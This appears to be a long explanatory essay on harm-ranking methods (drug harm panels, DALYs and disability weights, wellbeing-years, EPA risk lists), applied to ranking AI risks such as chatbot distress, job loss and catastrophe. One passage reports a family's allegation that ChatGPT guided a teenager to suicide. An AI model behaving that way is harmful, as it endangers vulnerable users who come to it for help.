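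Bonomo, Norman and colleagues (2019), in *The Australian drug harms ranking study*, tested how much the number of users affects a drug's rank. They first ranked 22 drugs as the UK panel had done. Then they multiplied each score for harm to users by the share of Australians who used the drug, and rescaled the weights to fit the new ranges. Cannabis rose from 13th place to 4th. Fentanyls, which were the most harmful to the individual user, fell from 4th to 17th because only about 0.1% of people used them.

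Both rankings are valid, since someone deciding whether to take a drug needs the harm per user and a health minister needs the total harm. But the total depends on how researchers count users. The Australian figures counted anyone who had used cannabis in the past year, but counted smokers only if they smoked daily and drinkers only if they drank at risky levels. A stricter count for cannabis would probably have put it below heroin, which was only 0.4 points behind on a scale of 100.

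Psychological damage from chatbots could likewise rank low by harm to the average user and high by total harm. If a panel's instructions do not specify which measure to use, its members may use a mixture of both.

### The same method in other countries

Crépault, Russell and colleagues (2026) answered the criticism in *Drug harms in Canada* by having their panel score total harm on every criterion. Broman and colleagues (2026) held a similar meeting in the United States and published the results as *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*.

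| Panel | First | Second | How the panel scored harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2010 | Alcohol, 72 | Heroin, 55 | Per user |
| Australia, 2019 | Alcohol, 77 | Crystal methamphetamine, 66 | Per user, with a second ranking by total |
| Canada, 2026 | Alcohol, 79 | Tobacco, 45 | Total |
| United States, 2026 | Fentanyl, 90 | Methamphetamine, 84 | Severity and number of users together |

European and New Zealand panels also ranked alcohol first. According to Drug Science, the organisation that grew out of Nutt's committee, the New Zealand panel did so both for the whole population and for young people. The New Zealand researchers added criteria for spiritual harm and harm across generations. They had planned these only for a study of Māori, but the panel found them useful for everyone. Adding a criterion is an easy fix when a framework omits a kind of harm, as the MIT rubric omitted psychological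 harm.

The American panel put alcohol fifth, with 73 points, almost the same score as in Britain, but the scores are not comparable because each panel had its own list, ranges and weights. Phillips, who ran the American meeting, told participants that earlier panels had counted both the severity of harm to users and the number of people harmed. The Australian and Canadian papers describe the earlier scores as per person, so the American ranking also differs from them in method.

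Broman and colleagues found that their scores correlated with those from the other countries at between 0.72 and 0.89, and took this as evidence that the results are valid. However, the studies were not independent, because Nutt or Phillips helped to run the Australian, Canadian and American meetings. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* notes that one senior author took part in all five earlier expert rankings, and that this probably helped them agree. The British and American scores correlated at 0.87, yet the drug ranked first in one country was fifth in the other.

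*Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* surveyed German addiction specialists, whose ratings correlated with the European panel's ranking at 0.73. The specialists rated alcohol, nicotine and cannabis as less harmful than the European panel did. The correlation between the British and European panels, which used the same criteria and facilitators, was 0.99.

### How much the weights changed

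Alcohol would still rank first in the UK study even if the weights changed a lot. The study gave harm to users 46% of the weight and harm to others 54%. A calculation from the published part scores shows that crack would overtake alcohol only if the weight on harm to users rose to about 69%.

The European panel in effect tested this by choosing its own weights. It gave crime a weight of 2.9%, compared with 10.2% from the UK panel. The European panel judged the family problems caused by alcohol to be four times as important as the crime caused by heroin, while the UK weights made the worst drug's effect on families slightly less important than the worst drug's effect on crime. Yet both panels' scores put alcohol, heroin and crack in the same order.

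In the American study, the weight on deaths from overdose could rise from 8.1% to 15% before the order of the top four drugs changed. Fentanyl stayed first even if that weight was zero, or if harm to users did not count at all. But tests like these change only the weights, not the scores. Methamphetamine, crack and heroin scored 84, 83 and 82, so small errors in the scores could easily reorder them. In Canada, cocaine finished a tenth of a point ahead of methamphetamine. Some panel members thought the estimate of methamphetamine use was too low, and a higher estimate would have swapped the two drugs.

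Drug rankings may be robust partly because many of the most harmful drugs score badly on many criteria. If one item were worse than another on every criterion, no set of weights could reverse their order. But in the earlier example, one AI harm is very bad for deaths and the other for distress, and their order changes between weights of 0.5 and 0.6. The stability of the drug rankings therefore gives a panel little reason to expect its ranking of AI risks to be stable too.

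### Harms that interact

A weighted sum also assumes that the criteria do not interact. Roughly, how a panel trades off some criteria must not depend on the levels of the others, a condition decision analysts call mutual preferential independence. Caulkins and colleagues argue that drug dependence violates this condition. A harmless substance that people cannot stop taking, like water, is not much of a social problem, and neither is a poison that nobody wants to take, like arsenic, but a substance that is both addictive and damaging is a serious problem.

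The same problem arises when ranking AI risks. Suppose a panel gives equal weight to the number of people a chatbot reaches and the harm it does to each of them. A harmless chatbot that reaches everyone scores 100 for reach and 0 for harm, an average of 50. A moderately harmful chatbot with moderate reach scores 40 on both, so it averages 40 and ranks as the smaller problem. Multiplying the two scores would correct this. More complicated formulas can handle other interactions, though Caulkins and colleagues warn that they are harder to explain and to get from a panel.

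Whole items can interact as well. Crack scored 54 in the UK study and powder cocaine 27, so a government that banned every drug scoring above 40 would ban crack and allow cocaine, even though crack is easy to make from cocaine. Caulkins and colleagues also objected to scoring mephedrone, a stimulant, on its own if people usually take it with alcohol. The Australian and Canadian panels still scored each drug as if people took it alone. For AI, a dangerous model and a race between developers could each be manageable alone but much worse together, and separate scores would not capture that.

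### Whose values the weights contain

Caulkins and colleagues argue that the public cannot safely leave weights to scientists, because weights are value judgments. They cite the UK panel's decision to give deaths from a drug's direct effects 80% of the weight of deaths from its indirect effects, and call it a statement about values. It must be partly that, but a swing weight also reflects the range of harm on each criterion, so readers cannot tell from the 80% alone how the panel valued either kind of death.

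Broman and colleagues agree that weights cannot be derived from data, and propose a public consultation in which groups such as politicians, police officers and drug users choose their own weights. MCDA makes this fairly easy because it keeps scores and weights separate. Experts could score AI risks for deaths and distress, and a group of citizens could then set the weights, much as lay groups deliberated over the US environmental rankings. This is impossible with the MIT severity scale because its anchors fixed how deaths compare with money before any expert gave a rating.

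A different set of weights may hardly change the ranking. *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* reports that applying the European panel's weights hardly altered the order of drugs in either group's ratings. Even so, trying different weights would show the people affected that the order did not depend on somebody else's values.

### The dispute over a single score

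Caulkins and colleagues had a deeper objection, that governments choose between policies rather than drugs, so even a perfect harm score would not settle what to do. Alcohol's first place would settle the matter if a government could remove all the harm from one drug, but banning alcohol would not do that, and it would create new harms. A drug's harm also depends on the law. For example, small illegal methamphetamine laboratories pollute their surroundings, and legal factories would not have to. The American panel counted criminal records and imprisonment among the harms of each drug, so an illegal drug scores higher partly because it is illegal.

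Caulkins and colleagues proposed replacing the ranking with a harm matrix, with a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under a proposed law. A minister would see from it that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to organs, while smoking kills far more people over decades. For AI, each risk could have one row with a particular safety measure and one without it. Experts in the MIT study answered questions about two scenarios, but they had to put all kinds of harm on one scale in both.

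Nutt replied in the same journal with "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011) quotes him calling the analysis imperfect but "good enough to be useful". He added that every legal classification of drugs already reduces their harms to a single point on a scale, so politicians are used to such figures. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, two Canadian researchers, supported him, arguing that governments were ignoring the evidence altogether and that using even a flawed harm scale would be a great improvement.

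Caulkins and colleagues answered that researchers should try to overcome the public's difficulty in following several dimensions instead of accepting it. Nutt's reply defends the ranking well as a way to show that the law treats alcohol and cannabis inconsistently, but less well as a way to choose a policy, because the score does not estimate what any change in the law would do. *Psychopharmacology of Methamphetamine in Relation to the United Kingdom Sentencing Guidance* uses the 2010 scores to compare methamphetamine with other drugs, but warns against treating them as sentencing tables.

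The two sides' proposals are closer than their argument suggests, because MCDA requires a panel to fill in most of a harm matrix before it calculates an overall score. A panel on AI risks could publish that matrix first, then the weights and the resulting ranking. Readers who reject the weights could still use the matrix.

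## The Global Burden of Disease: converting harms to one unit

The drug panels chose new weights at each meeting, so nobody can compare their scores across lists. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD), a long-running study of what people around the world die and suffer from, instead measures both death and illness in a fixed unit, years of healthy life lost. An AI risk assessment can use the same unit to compare depression in chatbot users with a small chance of mass death.

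### Healthy years lost

The unit's official name is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), and one DALY is one healthy year lost. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, explain the current method. The total for any cause of harm has two parts:

healthy years lost = years of life lost + years lived with disability

years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

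years lived with disability = people affected × disability weight × years in that state

"Disability" here means any loss of health, even a short one. The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death. Someone who spends two years in a state with a weight of 0.2 loses 0.4 healthy years, and someone who dies with 35 years left loses 35.

Early editions of the GBD gave extra weight to the years of young adults and discounted future years, but Turner and colleagues note that it has dropped both practices. Discounting affects the comparison of AI harms because a death takes away years far in the future, while a depressive episode takes away part of this year. At the 3% a year that the GBD once used, 35 lost years count as about 22.

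### From paired comparisons to weights

The first large set of weights, published in 1996, came from a panel of ten health experts who assessed 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Critics objected that so few professionals, mostly from rich countries, had set the weights for illnesses that mainly affect the poor.

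For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues therefore surveyed 13,902 members of the public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. In the main task, a paired comparison, respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people, each with a different health problem, and chose the healthier one. The household surveys included 15 such questions per person. Nobody had to give a number, so people with little schooling could take part.

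The researchers turned these choices into numbers by assuming that people disagree most about states that are almost equally bad. Their statistical model, called a probit regression, gives each state a value v and assumes that:

probability that people judge A healthier than B = Φ(v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero corresponds to half the respondents choosing A, a gap of 1 to 84%, and a gap of 2 to about 98%. The model finds the values that best fit all the answers.

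These values show how far apart the states are, but not how bad any of them is compared with death. To measure that, one version of the web survey asked respondents to compare the benefits of a programme that saves lives with those of a programme that prevents an illness, for 30 of the states. For example, if people think that preventing 5,000 lifelong cases of an illness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the illness has a weight of 1,000 / 5,000, or 0.2. The researchers used the answers for these 30 states to place all 220 states in the study between 0 and 1.

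Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 people from four European countries and updated the weights. Here are some of them, with the time in each state that equals one lost year of life:

| Health state | Weight | Years in this state as bad as one lost year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Mild anaemia | 0.004 | 250 |
| Mild anxiety disorder | 0.030 | 33 |
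| Mild depression | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 | 2.5 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 1.5 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 1.3 |

A panel that uses the GBD weights no longer has to choose its own swing weights for death and depression. Under these weights, a death that takes away 35 years of life equals about 240 year-long cases of mild depression. The hypothetical drug-style panel that gave deaths a weight of 0.6 treated one death as equal to 1,500 such cases, so depression counts about six times as much relative to death under the GBD weights.

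### How far countries agree

Salomon and colleagues found in 2012 that each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or more, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Results from the web survey, in which 93% of respondents had higher education, correlated at 0.89 with those from Tanzania, where only 1% did. This is good evidence that people in very different places roughly agree on which health problems are worse.

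However, individual weights can differ widely even when the correlation is high. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries* repeated the exercise with 37,318 people in Japan. The Japanese weights correlated highly with the GBD's, but 55 of 226 differed by more than a factor of two. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) surveyed a poor community in Cape Town. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites this survey as evidence that the global weights still do not match the preferences of such communities.

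The agreement between countries is also not evidence that they agree on how bad illness is relative to death, which is the comparison that matters most for AI risks. If people in one country thought every illness twice as bad relative to death as people in another did, their answers to the paired comparisons could still be identical. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether countries agree on this trade-off, because the household surveys did not ask about it. They used only the web survey to anchor the scale to death, and 44% of its respondents lived in the United States.

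The later European surveys also asked the public about this trade-off, but Salomon and colleagues did not use the answers because a separate analysis suggested that they were not valid. They reused the anchor from the earlier web survey instead. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* concludes that such questions are probably too complex for the general public. The exchange rate between depression and death is therefore one of the least secure parts of the method.

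### What else the weights depend on

Small changes to a condition's description can change its weight a lot. The first description of complete hearing loss did not mention difficulty communicating or relating to other people, and the weight was 0.033. Adding these effects raised it to 0.215. For a treated spinal cord injury below the neck, mentioning incontinence raised the weight from 0.047 to 0.296. Nobody has yet written and tested a description of chatbot dependence, and its weight could differ several-fold depending on whether the description mentioned lost friendships.

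The model can also overestimate the difference between two health states when most people agree on which is worse. For example, almost everyone would say that a person who has lost one finger is healthier than a person who has lost two. That agreement would produce a wide estimated gap, even if everyone thought the difference was small. The many comparisons with other states reduce this error but may not remove it.

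A more basic dispute is over what the weights should measure. *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease* describes the objection that health cannot be separated from general welfare, since the same symptom may be a nuisance in one society and a source of shame in another. The GBD responded by asking only who is healthier, not who has the better life. This probably helped the countries agree, but it means the unit cannot count harms other than health problems, such as losing a job.

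### Unemployment and wellbeing-years

Research on life satisfaction offers a way to include unemployment. *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), from the UK's finance ministry, HM Treasury, tells officials how to count wellbeing in the costs and benefits of a policy. Its unit, the wellbeing-year, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

The guidance cites a review that found unemployed people report life satisfaction about 0.5 points lower than people in work. Another estimate, for the UK, is 0.46 points. The loss lasts as long as the unemployment does, since people do not seem to get used to being out of work. The analysis held income and health constant, so the figure leaves out lost wages and any illness that unemployment causes.

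To convert wellbeing-years to healthy years, the Treasury compared the two scales at both ends. People without health problems report life satisfaction of about 8. The bottom end is the level at which life is no better than death, and there is little evidence on where that is. In one small study, people put it at about 2. But the number of people who report satisfaction of 2 or below is higher than the number who take their own lives, which suggests that the level is lower. The Treasury assumed 1, which makes one healthy year equal to 8 − 1 = 7 wellbeing-years.

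The Treasury made this conversion for the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a similar unit that counts healthy years gained, so using it for DALYs requires treating the two units as equal. The guidance also implies a lower exchange rate of 5.4 wellbeing-years per healthy year, because it values a healthy year at about £70,000 in 2019 prices and recommends £13,000 for a wellbeing-year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that only the lower end of its range of values for a wellbeing-year was set to match the value of a healthy year. The recommended £13,000 is the midpoint between that lower value and a higher one based on how income affects life satisfaction.

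### The three harms in one unit

The calculation below uses invented numbers of cases and deaths to show how the unit works. It assumes that all the harms occur in the same period and that none of the cases would have happened without AI. It does not discount future years.

| Harm | Assumptions | Calculation | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological damage | One million people have mild depression for six months | 1,000,000 × 0.145 × 0.5 | 72,500 |
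| Job displacement | One million people are out of work for a year and lose 0.5 points of life satisfaction | 1,000,000 × 0.5 / 7 | About 71,000 |
| Catastrophe, 1% chance | One million people die, each losing 35 years | 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 35 | 350,000 |
| Catastrophe, 0.1% chance | The same | 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 35 | 35,000 |

The catastrophe is almost five times as bad as either of the other harms if its probability is 1%, but only about half as bad if its probability is 0.1%. The ranking changes at about 0.2%, or one chance in 480.

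No one can measure whether the true probability is above or below 0.2%. Months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not settle such questions, and the forecasts for 2030 that Saeri and colleagues cite range from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. The 0.01% forecast was for the deaths of at least 800 million people. At 35 healthy years lost per death, the expected loss is 2.8 million healthy years, far more than anything in the table. A forecaster who thinks such a disaster very unlikely would therefore still rank it first on this measure.

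The estimated losses from depression and unemployment are too close to rank. The 95% uncertainty interval for the weight of mild depression runs from 0.099 to 0.209, which gives 49,500 to 104,500 healthy years. If the cases were moderate instead of mild, the loss would be 198,000 healthy years. For unemployment, setting the bottom of the life satisfaction scale at 0 or 2 instead of 1 gives about 62,500 or 83,000 healthy years, and using the exchange rate implied by the Treasury's recommended prices gives about 93,000.

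The near tie comes mostly from the assumptions about duration. A weight of 0.145 equals about one point of life satisfaction, twice the loss from unemployment, but in the example the depression lasts half as long. If the unemployed workers took two years to find jobs, their loss would double.

### How much distress, and how much of it AI causes

The million cases of depression are an assumption, and the available data don't yet support an estimate. The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the percentage of the company's users who showed each of three warning signs in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, and the same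 calculation gives the third.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so their numbers should not be added together. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect, and that finding a useful share of them means accepting some false alarms. Because the signs are so rare, false alarms can make up most of the cases flagged. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis and the system finds all of them, but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and about 70% of those flags would be false alarms.

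Even perfect detection would measure only how common distress is among users. People were suicidal or psychotic before chatbots existed, and some people who are now type their thoughts into ChatGPT. About 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023, according to the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health. This annual survey figure is not directly comparable with a weekly figure from chat logs, but it shows that OpenAI could find very large numbers of suicidal users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

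The share of distress that AI causes can change the ranking as much as the probability of catastrophe does. As a deliberately extreme case, suppose 560,000 people at any time are in a state as bad as acute schizophrenia. Over a year, they would lose about 436,000 healthy years. If AI caused every case, the loss would exceed that from the catastrophe at a 1% probability. If AI caused one case in a hundred, the loss from AI would be about 4,400 healthy years, far below every row in the table.

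Experiments can help separate cause from coincidence, but the first results are mixed. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who spent more time on it each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. In another 2025 trial, researchers at Dartmouth College gave 106 people a chatbot built for therapy and put 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression improved more in the chatbot group. This was a specialised system under close supervision, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbots, but it means that chatbots could, on balance, worsen depression in some users and relieve it in others.

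OpenAI also reports that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of replies that met the company's standards from 27% to 92% in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. This suggests that developers can change how a model responds to vulnerable people, but the test did not measure what happened to users.

Deaths could add more than depression to the total for psychological damage. The Australian Psychological Society mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. If a teenager who dies loses 70 years, 1,000 such deaths add up to 70,000 lost healthy years, almost as many as the million cases of mild depression. Anyone estimating the psychological harm from chatbots should therefore first examine whether chatbots cause or prevent suicides, even though suicides are a tiny fraction of the cases.

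### What the conversion leaves out

Some psychological harm never becomes an illness. Loneliness has no disability weight of its own, but the Treasury's guidance cites an estimate that moving from moderate to mild loneliness raises life satisfaction by 0.7 points. If chatbots moved a million people from mild to moderate loneliness for a year, the same conversion would put the loss at 100,000 healthy years, more than for the million cases of depression. The guidance cautions that it is unclear how much of the link between loneliness and life satisfaction is causal.

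The job displacement figure excludes lost wages, which may be what displaced workers care about most. It also excludes depression caused by job loss. Analysts could add those cases separately, but they would have to check that the total for psychological damage did not already include the same people. HM Treasury warns of double counting when analysts add life satisfaction effects to health effects for the same harm.

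For the catastrophe, the calculation counts the years that the dead would have lived, but not injuries, grief or the collapse of hospitals and food supplies. If everyone died, it would also leave out anyone who would otherwise have been born later. It counts political harms only if they make people ill or kill them. A government that used AI to abolish elections without violence would cause no loss of healthy years, though the MIT rubric puts authoritarian lock-in on its highest level.

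The total also ignores who bears the harm. Turner and colleagues describe the standard principle for using QALYs as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", meaning that a healthy year counts the same whoever gains it. They also describe methods that relax this principle, for example by giving more weight to severely ill people or by showing how gains and losses fall on different groups. Using one of these methods for AI risks would require another value judgment from the panel.

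### When tiny probabilities dominate

Ranking harms by expected total has a consequence that many people find hard to accept: a disaster with enough victims will rank first, no matter how small its probability. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 was one in a million. If eight billion people each lost 35 healthy years, the expected loss would be 280,000 healthy years, almost four times the loss from the million cases of depression. If future generations count too, the figure could be millions of times larger, and no harm to living people could match it.

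One reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which men of that age don't worry about. A threshold has the same problem as the MIT study's 10% reference line, because splitting a danger into several entries can push each of them below it. A 0.05% chance of a million deaths counts as 17,500 lost healthy years if it is one entry, but as zero if it is split into ten entries of 0.005% each.

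Another reply is that an estimate based on weak evidence should be adjusted strongly towards what one would have expected beforehand, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011. This is sensible when someone calculates a huge expected benefit from a few guesses. It is less useful for settling disputes about AI, because people disagree about both the evidence and what to expect before seeing it.

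Some philosophers accept that tiny probabilities of enormous harms can take priority. Hayden Wilkinson defends this view with a series of small steps. Most people would accept a very slightly lower chance of success to save vastly more lives. Repeating that trade many times leads from a near-certain rescue to a minute chance of saving an astronomical number of people. Anyone who rejects this last option must either reject one of the trades or deny that the last option is better than the first when each is better than the one before. Critics may see the length of the series as a reason to doubt the individual steps.

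This objection matters little for a catastrophe with a probability near 0.2%, which is about as likely as the house fires people insure against. It is strongest against estimates such as one in a million, where an error in the forecaster's reasoning is far more likely than the event.

### When small harms dominate

The same arithmetic lets enough minor harms outweigh a death. A tension headache has a weight of 0.037, so about 8.3 million people with a headache for one hour lose as much healthy life as one person who dies with 35 years left. T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of sum. In his example, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly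 as serious as his.

Alastair Norcross replies that we accept such trade-offs all the time. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people oppose it because it would make many journeys slightly longer. Defenders of Scanlon can answer that each driver also benefits from the higher limit and accepts a small risk in return, whereas the technician gets nothing from the match.

Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position, on which many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough compared with it. No number of headaches could then outweigh a death, but enough lost legs might. A panel using this rule would have to decide whether six months of mild depression is serious enough to count against a death, because if it is not, even a billion cases could not outweigh one death.

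It is also unclear which AI harm is smaller, because the answer depends on whether one compares individual losses before or after the event. Afterward, each victim of the catastrophe has lost 35 years and each depressed user has lost the equivalent of about 26 days, so the catastrophe ranks first. Beforehand, nobody knows who the victims will be, so the expected loss is averaged over everyone at risk. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths among eight billion people gives each person a one in eight million chance of dying, which is an average loss of about two minutes of life. A million cases of depression among 800 million users is an average loss of about 48 minutes per user, so depression ranks first.

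## The US environmental rankings: separate lists and group deliberation

Converting deaths, depression and unemployment into healthy years gives one list, but its order depends on exchange rates that are hard to defend. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) avoided exchange rates by keeping different types of harm on separate lists. About 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems, from indoor radon to oil spills. They produced one ranking each for cancer, other health effects, damage to ecosystems, and damage to welfare, such as hazy views and corroded materials, and did not combine the four.

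### Four lists and no total

In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, Morgenstern (1987), the head of EPA's policy analysis office, described the difficulty of adding different kinds of risk together. He asked whether people care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or about more stomach illness today. He wrote that even with accurate estimates of both risks, EPA would not know how to value them.

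Four work groups, one for each kind of harm, spent about nine months on the rankings. They judged the risk that remained with existing controls in place. They did not consider how controllable the risk was, whether people had chosen to take it, who benefited from the activity that caused it, or whether EPA had the legal power to act. Morgenstern admits that leaving out controllability also made the project less threatening to the staff, because the results were not recommendations about EPA's priorities.

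No problem ranked high on all four lists, and none ranked low on all four. The main patterns were:

| Pattern | Problems |
|---|---|
| High on three lists, or at least medium on all four | Common outdoor air pollutants, ozone-layer depletion, pesticide residues on food, other pesticide risks such as runoff |
| High for both kinds of health risk, low for ecosystems and welfare | Indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, hazardous air pollutants, workers' exposure to chemicals, consumer products |
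| High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Global warming, pollution of rivers and lakes, damage to wetlands and estuaries, mining |
| Medium or low | Hazardous waste sites, leaking storage tanks, other groundwater contamination |

A problem that ranks above another on all four lists is still the larger one, however the lists are weighted. This gives only a partial order, and comparing the remaining pairs, such as radon and global warming, requires a value judgment.

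If AI harms were ranked separately by deaths, distress and lost livelihoods, the top harms would probably be catastrophe, psychological damage and job displacement, respectively. A funder could see from the lists that choosing between these harms is a value judgment. But a funder with one budget would still have to weigh them against each other, and might not disclose how it did so.

### How the staff ranked cancer risks

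Even a list for a single disease required a lot of judgment. The cancer group's report, an appendix to EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), shows how little data lay behind some of the places:

| Place | Problem | Estimated cancers a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Workers' exposure to chemicals | About 250 | Four substances, out of more than 20,000 |
| 1 (tied) | Indoor radon | 5,000 to 20,000 | Exposure in homes |
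| 3 | Pesticide residues on food | About 6,000 | Seven substances, extrapolated to 200 |
| 4 (tied) | Other indoor air pollution | 3,500 to 6,500 | Mostly tobacco smoke |
| 4 (tied) | Consumer products | 100 to 135 | Four chemicals, out of about 10,000 |
| 7 | Ozone-layer depletion | 10,000 extra deaths a year by 2100 | Projection |
| 8 | Abandoned hazardous waste sites | Just over 1,000 | 35 sites, extrapolated to about 25,000 |

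The group ranked one risk higher because it was poorly understood and another lower for the same reason. Workers' exposure tied for first place, despite only 250 estimated cancers, because thousands of untested substances might cause many more. Ozone depletion came seventh because its estimates were so uncertain, although the group wrote that it would rank higher if the estimates were correct. Each decision is defensible, but they are inconsistent with each other. A panel on AI risks could easily be inconsistent in the same way when ranking a catastrophe that has no precedent and a form of distress that few people have studied.

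Some members of the group objected to numbering the problems, because the differences between adjacent problems might be impossible to discern. The group compromised by numbering them within five broad categories and warned against relying on the exact order. To avoid double counting, it left wetlands and estuaries off the numbered list because other entries already included their cancer risks. It still found overlaps in many of the entries it ranked.

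### Risk, spending and public opinion

The staff's rankings matched EPA's priorities poorly. Morgenstern lists indoor radon, indoor air pollution, ozone depletion, global warming, pesticides and workers' exposure among the high-risk areas that received little effort. Hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks received a lot of effort although their risks were medium or low.

EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion. *Comparing perceptions of risk* compares the experts' priorities with a March 1990 poll, in which 66% of Americans called hazardous waste sites a very serious problem, but only 22% said this of indoor air pollution and 17% of radon. The public did agree with the experts that ozone depletion was serious, with 60% calling it a very serious problem.

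GAO, Congress's audit office, traced part of the mismatch to the dozen or so environmental statutes that gave EPA its powers. Each had its own philosophy and standards, which left the agency little room to move money between problems. Morgenstern adds that EPA had to answer for every missed legal goal, even if it had been working on something more important.

The mismatch does not prove that EPA was wasting its money. Morgenstern points out that industrial water pollution may have ranked low because EPA had spent so much on controlling it, and the risk could return if the spending stopped. The rankings measured what more effort might achieve, and could not be used to judge the harm from a spending cut. Morgenstern thought this explanation worked less well for hazardous waste, where risks seemed low even without a long history of control.

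It also doesn't prove that the public was mistaken. The staff had deliberately ignored whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fair. Someone who lives near a leaking waste dump did not choose the danger and may get nothing in return, so they can reasonably object to it more than to a larger risk at home. Poll respondents could consider these factors, so they may have been answering a different question from EPA's staff as well as disagreeing about the facts.

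### The attempt to merge the lists

In 1989 a new EPA administrator, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the rankings. He also asked it to merge, as far as possible, the two health lists into one and the ecological and welfare lists into another. The board's 39-member committee responded in *Reducing Risk* (1990).

The committee's health experts doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available. They named outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure, indoor pollution and drinking water as the four areas with the strongest evidence of high risk. The ecology and welfare experts sorted problems into high, medium and low groups but did not rank them within each group. The attempt to merge the lists therefore produced a less detailed ranking than the one it was supposed to improve.

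The ecology experts put habitat destruction, species loss, ozone depletion and climate change in the high group because each affected a very large area and would take a very long time to reverse. The committee argued that such problems can deserve a high rank even when the data are incomplete, and compared early action to an insurance premium. This argument gives a panel a consistent rule for uncertain risks, which the cancer group had lacked. The rule would tend to rank an AI catastrophe above more familiar harms. But it needs some minimum standard of evidence, or anyone could put a risk in the high group by imagining a large and permanent disaster.

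The committee also criticised the original list of 31 problems. EPA's staff had divided environmental problems to match the agency's laws and programmes, so the list mixed pollutants, their sources and the people exposed to them. It had no entry for the general loss of species, for which EPA had no programme.

According to the EPA Journal (1991), Reilly used the release of the new report to start a national debate on whether Congress and EPA should rely more on science, particularly comparisons of risk, when setting priorities. States were already making their own comparisons. In Vermont, a public advisory committee ranked the state's environmental problems in November 1990. People also used the staff's original rankings in a way the staff had not planned. Louisiana State University's law school, introducing *Unfinished Business* to students, says it became "a cudgel" in the fight to require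 cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections.

### Whether to rank problems or solutions

In November 1992 the research organisation Resources for the Future held a three-day conference on EPA's plans. Its papers were published as *Worst things first?*, with a preface by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding. Critics there argued that EPA was asking the wrong question, because a country needs solutions and ranking problems does not provide them. In her chapter, Mary O'Brien proposed that the nation address its environmental problems instead of ranking them.

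Suppose one pollutant causes 1,000 deaths a year and another causes 100. With $10 million, an agency could prevent either 10 deaths from the first or 50 from the second. If it tackled the worst problem first, it would save 10 lives instead of 50. A list of problems also makes it easy to miss measures that help with several of them at once. Saving energy, for example, reduces greenhouse gases, local air pollution and oil imports.

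Analysts who start with solutions also know when to stop studying a problem. If they are choosing between two filters, they can stop once they know which one prevents more harm for the money. Analysts who rank the problem itself may study its size for years without changing anyone's decision.

Morgenstern had already replied to this in 1987. He conceded that without studying controllability, EPA could not be certain that moving money towards larger risks would help. But he suspected that the first measures against any problem are usually the most cost-effective, and that those against a large, neglected problem are very cost-effective. Research, public education and drafting new laws would probably be worthwhile even where ordinary regulation would not work.

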